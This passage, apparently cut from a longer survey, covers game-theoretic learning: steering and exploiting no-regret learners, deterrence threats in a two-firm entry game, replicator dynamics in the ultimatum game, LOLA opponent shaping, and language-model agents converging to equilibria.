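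An opponent using exponential weights would not keep advancing like this. After a few hundred preemptions at the start of the game, holding back would have a much higher total than advancing, and an opponent that gets 0 would switch to holding back. The stubborn opponent satisfies the no-regret condition only because the condition applies to the game as a whole. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result that an agent can learn to steer a learner with low adaptive regret, which has to do well over every stretch of rounds. An opponent that advances through 1,000 preemptions in a row does not have low adaptive regret.

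Zhang and colleagues also find that the agent needs to learn which best response each of its strategies would bring about, because the opponent's payoffs matter to it only through those responses. The agent can therefore divide its strategies into regions by response. If it can estimate these regions in a share of the game that shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer, it can then commit to a strategy and get about its Stackelberg value. It should allow for errors by choosing a strategy well inside the desired region. In the two-firm tree with a payoff of 0 for preemption, always preempting is the strategy furthest inside the region for Hold back.

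The agent may be able to make this estimate if it knows something about the opponent's algorithm. Zhang and colleagues give a method for use against a learner that has two strategies and changes its behaviour only in directions that raise its payoff. The direction it moves shows which strategy is better for it against the agent's current mixture. They give another method for use against learners that use stochastic mirror ascent, a family of gradual updates, when the agent knows the step sizes and the function that shapes the updates.

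### An opponent's choice of algorithm

The opponent may not know the agent's payoffs either. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies a learner that knows only how likely each of several types of agent is. The learner commits to an algorithm, and the agent then chooses whichever sequence of moves earns it the most. If the learner considers only no-regret algorithms, it can compute the best one efficiently. With this algorithm, the learner in effect offers each type of agent a long-run outcome, and switches to an algorithm with low swap regret if the agent departs from that outcome.

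The restriction can lower the learner's payoff. In the two-firm example, every no-regret opponent lets a patient agent earn about 4 per round, which is possible only if the opponent nearly always holds back and earns about 3. An opponent that always advanced would earn 4, because the agent would have no reason to preempt. But this opponent would earn 0 against an agent that gets 3 from preempting instead of 1, because that agent prefers preempting to allowing.

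Suppose the opponent instead advances until the agent has preempted in slightly more than two-thirds of all rounds, and then holds back for the rest. The ordinary agent would average slightly less than 2 by preempting for that long, so it allows every advance. The agent that likes preempting persists, and the opponent then averages about 1 per round. If the chance of meeting this agent is *w*, the opponent expects about 4 − 3*w* per round, which is more than the 3 it would get from a no-regret algorithm when *w* is below one third. Refusing to learn quickly can therefore protect an opponent better than a regret guarantee, if the agent knows that the opponent will refuse.

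Without the no-regret restriction, finding the best algorithm appears to be much harder. The method in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* gets arbitrarily close to the optimum. It is efficient if either the game or the number of agent types is small, but its running time grows exponentially when both are large. The paper also proves that a key step, deciding whether any algorithm can keep every type of agent's payoff at or below a given level, is NP-hard.

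### The difficulty of finding the best exploitation

Even an agent that knows the opponent's payoffs and algorithm may be unable to calculate its best sequence of moves. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) showed this for opponents that use multiplicative weights. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a broad class of deterministic mean-based rules, which use a fixed formula to set the opponent's move probabilities from the history of play. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can guarantee that the agent's average payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best possible. This is true even if the agent can mix its moves in each round.

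Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's proof turns the independent set problem, which is known to be hard, into a game. The problem is to find the largest group of points in a network such that no two are linked. In the game, the agent chooses a point by first spending rounds to activate it and later collecting a reward from it. The opponent has extra moves that act as alarms, limiting the agent's reward if the agent activates linked points. An agent that could come close to the highest reward would therefore have found a large group of unlinked points. Earlier work had shown that it is hard even to distinguish certain networks whose largest group of unlinked points is full size from others where it is at most 1/128 of that size.

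This hardness result is about large games, because the number of moves in the construction grows with the number of rounds. A small game can be easy to solve. In Deng and colleagues' example, the opponent's totals depend only on how often the agent has played Top and Bottom. If the learner uses only these totals, the agent has about 500,000 cases to consider in 1,000 rounds, which a computer can work through quickly. The result is also about finding the best exploitation, not the best commitment. An agent can compute its Stackelberg strategy efficiently in a matrix game, and this already guarantees it about 4 in the two-firm example.

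The agent can plan more easily in zero-sum games, but it has much less to gain. It cannot make a move that hurts both players, because whatever it loses, the opponent wins. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the agent comes close to its best possible total by best responding each round to the opponent's current mixture. The agent's payoff above the value of the game cannot exceed the opponent's regret.

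Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, use penalty kicks to illustrate the gains that remain. A goalkeeper learns which side to favour from a kicker's past shots, and a kicker who knows the learning rule alternates sides to profit from each adjustment. Against a well-studied class of learning rules, the kicker's total gain over *T* kicks can grow in proportion to √*T*, so the average gain per kick shrinks towards zero. The total can still grow at this rate when the goalkeeper's records contain random errors, provided that the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/√*t* and some strategy can exploit the goalkeeper's average long-run response.

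## How play settles after further learning

After the opponent switches to Hold back, both players may keep learning. The opponent may try advancing again, and the agent may stop preempting. In the two-firm example, play can then settle in four ways.

| Outcome | Conditions | Payoffs per round, agent's first |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent stays deterred | The agent preempts enough of the later advances, or the opponent stops trying them | Close to (4, 3) |
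| Play returns to the subgame-perfect outcome | The agent allows advances, and the opponent tries them often enough to find out | (2, 4) |
| Play cycles | The agent relaxes while the opponent holds back, and preempts again when it relapses | Varying |
| Both sides hold out | The agent keeps preempting and the opponent keeps advancing | (1, 0) |

### Exploration after the switch

Suppose the opponent now advances with probability *e* in each round to explore, and the agent preempts every time. The agent gets 1 in those rounds and 4 in the others, so it averages 4 − 3*e*. This is more than the 2 it earned before it began preempting, as long as *e* is below two-thirds. An opponent that moves at random in a tenth of rounds advances in about 5 percent of all rounds, so the agent averages 3.85 and the opponent 2.85. Each preempted advance also lowers the opponent's estimate for Advance by another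 10 percent, which strengthens the deterrent.

If the agent has preempted only three times, the opponent goes back to advancing after a single allowed trial. It takes longer to do so if the agent has preempted more often.

| Preemptions so far | Estimate for Advance | Allowed trials before the opponent returns to Advance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.92 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.36 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 12 |
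| Very many | Near 0 | 14 |

If the opponent tries Advance in 5 percent of rounds, fourteen trials take about 280 rounds. An agent that drops its threat at the start of this period gets 2 from each trial instead of 1, so it is 14 ahead when the opponent returns to advancing. From then on it averages about 2.1 per round instead of 3.85, so it loses that gain within eight rounds. An agent that judged the change by the first 280 rounds would wrongly conclude it no longer needed the threat.

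An agent that can calculate the opponent's estimate does not have to preempt every trial. It can allow one whenever the current estimate is below about 2.89, because the new estimate would then stay below 3. In the long run, it preempts three trials in ten and averages 4 − 2.3*e*. With trials in 5 percent of rounds, this raises its payoff only from 3.85 to about 3.89, and a small error in its calculation could cause a relapse.

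Many learners explore less as time passes, so the opponent can stay deterred after the agent stops preempting. Suppose the opponent tries Advance with probability 1/*t* in round *t*. By round 1,000 it has made about seven trials since the switch. If the agent preempted all of them, the estimate is about 1.4 and the opponent needs ten allowed trials to recover. The expected number of further trials reaches ten only around round 22 million. If the probability fell as 1/*t*² instead, the opponent would probably never make ten more trials.

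### When both players learn from their own payoffs

When the opponent explores, the agent also gains experience with both of its own moves, and an agent that considers only the current round comes to prefer Allow. Play returns to the subgame-perfect equilibrium in this way in the averaging model of Jehiel and Samet, where every player keeps exploring with a small fixed probability. Each player therefore reaches all of its nodes repeatedly. The player who moves last learns its best move first, and the players before it then learn to expect that move.

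The outcome changes if the players remember only the latest payoff from each move and never explore. Jehiel and Samet prove that if no player gets the same payoff at two different endings, play eventually reaches the same ending in every round. Depending on the initial values, that can be any ending of the tree. In the two-firm example, suppose the agent once allowed an advance and received 0 because the opponent left. It now values Allow at 0 and Preempt at 1, while the opponent values Hold back at 3 and Advance at 4. The opponent advances, the agent preempts, and the opponent then holds back forever, so the agent has deterred it without intending to.

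Jehiel and Samet obtain a stronger result for games in which the learner either wins or loses. A learner with a strategy that guarantees a win will eventually win every round by remembering only the latest result of each move, whatever the other players do. It doesn't need to explore, provided its initial values are not negative. Suppose the opponent in the two-firm example counts any payoff of at least 3 as a win. Holding back guarantees a win, so an opponent that has lost by advancing and then won by holding back will never advance again. It would stay deterred even if the agent dropped the threat, because it is already winning every round.

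When payoffs have more than two levels, exploration can make a learner with such a short memory switch back and forth between branches. In one of Jehiel and Samet's examples, a single player chooses between a payoff of 2 and a second choice between 10 and −10. Whenever it explores by choosing −10, it starts taking the 2 instead, and it returns to the second choice only after another exploratory move. In the long run it gets 10 half the time and 2 half the time, however little it explores.

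Two learners can produce a similar cycle. Suppose the opponent remembers only its latest payoff from advancing, and the agent allows isolated advances but preempts if the opponent advances twice in a row. The opponent explores, gets 4 and advances again. The agent preempts, and the opponent holds back until its next exploratory move. The agent gets 2 and then 1, whereas preempting the first advance would have given it 1 and then 4, so each cycle leaves it 2 worse off. If the opponent instead learns with a step size of 0.1, it resumes advancing only after the agent has allowed two or three exploratory advances, and the agent does almost as well as by preempting them all.

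Laslier and Walliser (2005), in *A reinforcement learning process in extensive form games*, study players who choose each move with a probability proportional to the total payoff it has brought them. This process also converges to the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Preempting works slowly against such an opponent, because a payoff of 0 leaves the opponent's total for Advance unchanged. If the opponent's totals are 400 for Advance and 3 for Hold back, it holds back in less than 1 percent of rounds at first, and the agent would have to preempt about 730 times on average before the opponent held back half the time.

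### Threats that nobody tests

A threat can also survive among learners who would abandon it if they had to carry it out often enough. This can happen in the replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which a strategy's share of a large population grows when its payoff is above the population's average and shrinks when it is below. Economists also use the model to approximate some kinds of individual learning.

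Imagine many agents and many opponents who meet at random to play the two-firm game. Let *x* be the share of opponents that hold back and *y* the share of agents that allow advances. If every opponent takes the market when it can, the shares change at the rates

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(3-4y), \qquad \dot{y} = y(1-y)(1-x)$$

Holding back becomes more common as long as more than a quarter of agents preempt. Allowing also becomes more common, but the factor 1 − *x* slows this change as fewer opponents advance. The outcome depends on which change finishes first. If both shares start at one half, the share of opponents that hold back rises to 84 percent by the time only a quarter of agents still preempt. Advancing then becomes profitable again, and play moves to the subgame-perfect outcome. If 60 percent of opponents hold back at the start, nearly all opponents come to hold back before the agents finish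 adapting. About 28 percent of agents would still preempt an advance, which is enough to deter opponents.

The agents that still preempt do so because they have had too little reason to change, not to teach their opponents. This leaves open whether the threat survives when a few opponents keep advancing, by mistake or to explore, so that preempting continues to reduce the agents' reward.

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) studied how play settles in the ultimatum game. In its version, proposers offer responders between 1 and 40 units of a 40-unit pie, and each responder has a minimum offer it will accept. The subgame-perfect offer is 1. When there were no errors and all strategies were equally common at first, proposers learned to offer 9. A large share of responders would have accepted less, but enough would have refused that a lower offer was unprofitable.

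Gale and colleagues then added noise by having a small fraction of each population learn a random strategy, as if those players had mistaken this game for another. The table shows the most common final offer when 1 percent of proposers make such errors.

| Share of responders making errors | Most common final offer |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 |
| 1 percent | 7 |
| 0.1 percent | 3 |
| 0.01 percent | 1 |

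Errors by proposers produce low offers, and responders who refuse them lose money, which pushes responders towards accepting. Errors by responders keep replacing some who have learned to accept low offers with others who refuse them. If responders make enough errors compared with proposers, the refusals survive and offers stay high. Gale and colleagues argue that responders are likely to be more careless than proposers because they have less at stake when offers are low. When they let the amount of noise depend on the stakes, the final offer was 9 at every setting they tried from the same starting point.

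They analyse the mechanism in a smaller game with almost the same structure as the two-firm game. A proposer makes either a high offer, which gives both players 2, or a low one. The responder can accept the low offer, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1, or refuse it, which gives both nothing. When errors are rare and equally likely to produce either choice, high offers can persist only if responders make errors more than about 5.8 times as often as proposers. The game in the chain-store paradox has the same structure, so the result suggests how deterrence could survive there even with a single entrant and no doubt about the incumbent's type.

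The method of Gale and colleagues gives a much lower threshold in the two-firm game, which they do not consider. The agents need to be only about 1.87 times as noisy as the opponents. This is partly because preempting a quarter of advances deters the opponent, whereas proposers in the smaller game keep making high offers only if responders refuse at least a third of low ones. If the agents are twice as noisy as the opponents, play can settle where almost every opponent holds back and 40 percent of agents would preempt. The subgame-perfect outcome is also stable, so the starting shares still affect where play settles.

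A threat is less likely to survive if it has to be nearly certain to work. In the best-shot game, the first player makes either a large or a small contribution to a public good, and the second player can make up for a small one. The second player can discourage a small contribution only by refusing to make up for it about 89 percent of the time. Random errors would lead to refusal only half the time, which is not enough to sustain the threat. Gale and colleagues use this to explain why people in Prasnikar and Roth's experiments came close to the subgame-perfect outcome in the best-shot game but not in the ultimatum game. Prasnikar and Roth had attributed the difference to a conflict between fairness and strategic incentives.

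*Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* cautions against drawing conclusions about the full ultimatum game from one such small game. It finds a separate small game within the full game for each equilibrium that is not subgame perfect.

Gale and colleagues reach a different result from Jehiel and Samet because their second movers update differently. In Jehiel and Samet's averaging model, the agent compares the 2 it gets from allowing with the 1 it gets from preempting, counting only rounds when it had to choose, so it will allow advances even if it seldom faces the choice. In the replicator dynamics, the pressure to allow depends on the average payoff lost by preempting over all rounds, including those when the opponent holds back. If 5 percent of opponents advance, allowing raises the average payoff by only 0.05, and a low but steady rate of errors can outweigh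 this. Gale and colleagues note that their result would fail if every responder switched immediately to the better reply, however slight its advantage.

When Gale and colleagues started their simulations with every strategy equally common, offers of about 20 percent of the pie appeared quickly at almost every noise level. Some populations later drifted to the subgame-perfect offer, so an experiment that ended early could show a threat that would not last. Gale and colleagues expect random shocks to bring play to the subgame-perfect equilibrium over a far longer period, but they think this would take too long to matter in a laboratory.

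Players with explicit beliefs can also stop before reaching that equilibrium. *Learning with perfect information* (2004) considers players who leave their moves unchanged in parts of the tree they think play cannot reach, unless they could gain there. Their strategies and beliefs eventually settle in a self-confirming equilibrium. Because allowing an advance would gain it 1, an agent that obeyed this condition could still drop its threat without the opponent finding out.

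### Two no-regret learners facing a threat

A similar failure to test a branch can hurt the player who makes a threat. In *Game Manipulators*, Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues (2023) simulated players who learn to respond to a binding contract. A manipulator tells one player, Row, to pay a fee of 3. If Row refuses, the manipulator will pay Row 2 whenever Row plays Top. This bonus makes Top the better move for Row, and the other player, Column, then does best to answer with Left, which leaves Row worse off than if it had paid the fee.

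| Situation | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Manipulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Row pays the fee | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Row refuses | 6 | 14 | −2 |

When both players learned by multiplicative weights, Row came to refuse to pay, although backward induction predicts that Row will pay because paying earns it 7 and refusing earns it 6. The replicator dynamics, which approximates this algorithm when the learning steps are small, led to the same result. The manipulator lost 2 instead of gaining 3, so it would have done better to make no offer.

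Ramírez and colleagues explain that Row does better on average across Column's plans by refusing to pay and choosing Top. Both players begin with equal weights on their strategies, so Row initially expects 8.5 from this plan and at most 4.5 from any plan that involves paying. Row soon stops paying, which leaves Column little reason to learn the correct response to payment. Paying would be worth more than 6 to Row only if Column chose Right after a payment more than 80 percent of the time.

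In two variants, the learners did reach the subgame-perfect equilibrium. In one, Row promises to pass its bonus of 2 on to Column if Column chooses Right. In the other, a second manipulator threatens to pay Column for that move unless the first gives it a share of the fee. These cases are weak evidence that the learners follow backward induction, because refusing is here both the equilibrium choice and the one that looks best at the start. All the simulations use the same underlying game, but they show that a binding threat can fail if the other players stop exploring the alternative before learning how good it is.

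An agent that preempts in the two-firm tree avoids this difficulty because the value of holding back does not depend on what the agent has learned.

### Opponents that reason about the agent

Language models can form expectations about other players from the record of a game, without any change to their parameters. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks where play between such models will settle if nobody has trained them for the game. Kang assumes that each model learns to predict the others and eventually learns to best respond to its predictions, and proves that the models' behaviour then comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining repeated game along almost every path that play might follow.

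Play can settle even if the models do not always choose the best response at first. Kang treats each model as sampling a hypothesis about the other players according to how likely it seems, then responding to it. As evidence accumulates, one hypothesis dominates and the model's responses become stable. This requires each model to consider a limited set of hypotheses, give the true one some initial probability, and be able to use the observed moves to tell the hypotheses apart. Kang extends the result to models that learn their own payoffs from noisy observations, and reports supporting simulations of five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and contests between firms running promotions.

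The theorem leaves open which equilibrium the models will reach. In the repeated two-firm game, deterrence could last, with the opponent holding back because the agent would preempt any advance. Play could also return to the subgame-perfect outcome, in which the agent allows every advance. Both patterns are Nash equilibria, so neither player has a reason to change what it does along the path of play.

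An opponent that had learned to predict the agent and respond well would not keep fighting forever. If the agent always preempted and the opponent always advanced, the opponent would get 0, when it could guarantee itself 3 by holding back.

Kang's proof covers games in which the players move at the same time and everyone sees the moves afterwards. In the two-firm tree, an opponent that holds back may have no evidence to tell a real threat from an abandoned one. The proof also relies on a demanding assumption about initial beliefs. If the opponent never considers an agent that gives up after exactly 50 preemptions, it may fail to predict that agent correctly. Kang notes that other researchers have often found that language models depart from equilibrium play and change their choices when someone rewords the prompt.

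### When both sides hold out

The opponent may recognise that the agent is trying to teach it and decide to teach the agent instead, by advancing repeatedly so that the agent will learn to stop preempting. As in the earlier contest between equally patient players, the agent loses 1 and the opponent loses 3 in each round. If neither gives in for 100 rounds, the agent earns 100 instead of 200, and the opponent earns nothing instead of 300.

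In that contest, each player knew how long the other would hold out. A player without that knowledge may continue because it expects the other to stop soon. Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.95 and whoever gives in does so permanently. Preempting once more is worthwhile for the agent if it puts the chance that the opponent will give in at the next round at 2.6 percent or more. The opponent has more to lose and less to gain by holding out, so it needs the chance that the agent will give in to be about 13 percent. With a discount factor of 0.99, these figures fall to about 0.5 and 2.9 percent. Patient players can therefore prolong the contest even when each thinks the other is unlikely to give in at the next round, although the opponent always needs a higher probability than the agent does.

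Learning methods that try to shape each other can get into the same position. LOLA chooses each update by anticipating how it will affect the other player's next learning step. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* that "arrogant" behavior can prevent LOLA agents from converging. Each agent updates as though the other were an ordinary learner that will accommodate it, so when both do this, neither gets the response it assumed.

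The two-firm tree can illustrate the problem. As before, let *x* be the probability that the agent preempts an advance and *y* the probability that the opponent advances. If the opponent also uses LOLA and assumes that the agent learns with step size η, it changes *y* in the direction

$$1-4x+4\eta y$$

The first part, 1 − 4*x*, is the opponent's ordinary gradient. The last term is positive whenever the opponent advances, because advancing more often increases the payoff the agent loses by preempting. The agent's own LOLA gradient is −*y* + 4η(2 + *x*), as in the earlier calculation.

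If the agent preempts every advance, the opponent always advances, and each assumes a step size of 0.8 for the other, the agent's gradient is 8.6 and the opponent's is 0.2. Both gradients are positive, so both players continue, with payoffs of 1 for the agent and 0 for the opponent. An ordinary opponent would have a gradient of −3 and would start to advance less often. However, a step size of 0.8 is very large for a probability, and the opponent also starts to advance less often if it assumes anything below 0.75. It loses so much from fighting that it continues only if its estimate of its influence on the agent is extreme. Players with more equal losses would be more likely to get stuck in this conflict.

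Letcher and colleagues' correction, Stable Opponent Shaping, adjusts how much weight a player gives to trying to influence the other. It combines LOLA with LookAhead, a method in which a player anticipates the other's next step but does not try to change it. The correction reduces LOLA's shaping term when that term pushes too strongly against LookAhead's direction, and also when play is near a point where the players' ordinary gradients vanish. In the example above, reducing both shaping terms by a tenth is enough to make the opponent begin to hold back.

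Letcher and colleagues prove that their method converges to stable equilibria if play starts close enough to them, and that it avoids certain unstable points. They also report that it performed at least as well as LOLA in their experiments. The proofs don't ensure that the agent gets the outcome it wanted, because a game can have several stable equilibria and the opponent may prefer another one.

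### Opponents that learn from being exploited

The opponent's further learning can hurt the agent, depending on what the agent has taught it to do. Holding back is a best response to an agent that always preempts, so an opponent that gets better at responding to the agent's moves will keep holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, an opponent that keeps cooperating with a player who mostly defects is making a mistake that further learning can correct.

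*Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* studies errors of this second kind, which the opponent makes less often each time someone exploits them. For example, between sessions the poker program Libratus worked out new responses to the bet sizes its human opponents had used most. Suppose the opponent in the paper's stone game initially errs 90 percent of the time at a certain position, and each visit multiplies this probability by 0.99. After 41 games, the agent has won about 74 percent on average, but its chance of winning the next game has fallen below 60 percent.

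An agent might therefore try a strategy in practice games and rely on it only once it has enough evidence. The paper proves that this fails if the outcomes alone determine when practice stops. An opponent that sees the same outcomes can tell when the agent has enough evidence and correct its own error just before the next game. Deciding at random after practice whether to use the strategy doesn't help, because the opponent still knows when to change.

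The remedy is to make the stopping time unpredictable. The agent draws a secret random threshold, accumulates evidence that its chance of winning is above a target, and stops when the evidence reaches the threshold. Each game can add only a limited amount of evidence, so the opponent can't identify a moment when the agent is likely to stop.

This protection requires many practice games. Suppose the agent wants to win at least 60 percent of the time, starts with a strategy that wins 65 percent, and accepts a 5 percent risk of choosing a strategy that has already fallen below the target. If the agent sees only wins and losses, the paper's bounds imply that any procedure needs at least 120 practice games and that the proposed one needs at most about 125,000. No procedure can meet these requirements in general if the chance of winning can fall by more than about 0.04 percentage points per game.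 An opponent that corrects its errors faster than this may become unexploitable before the agent can confirm that the strategy still works.
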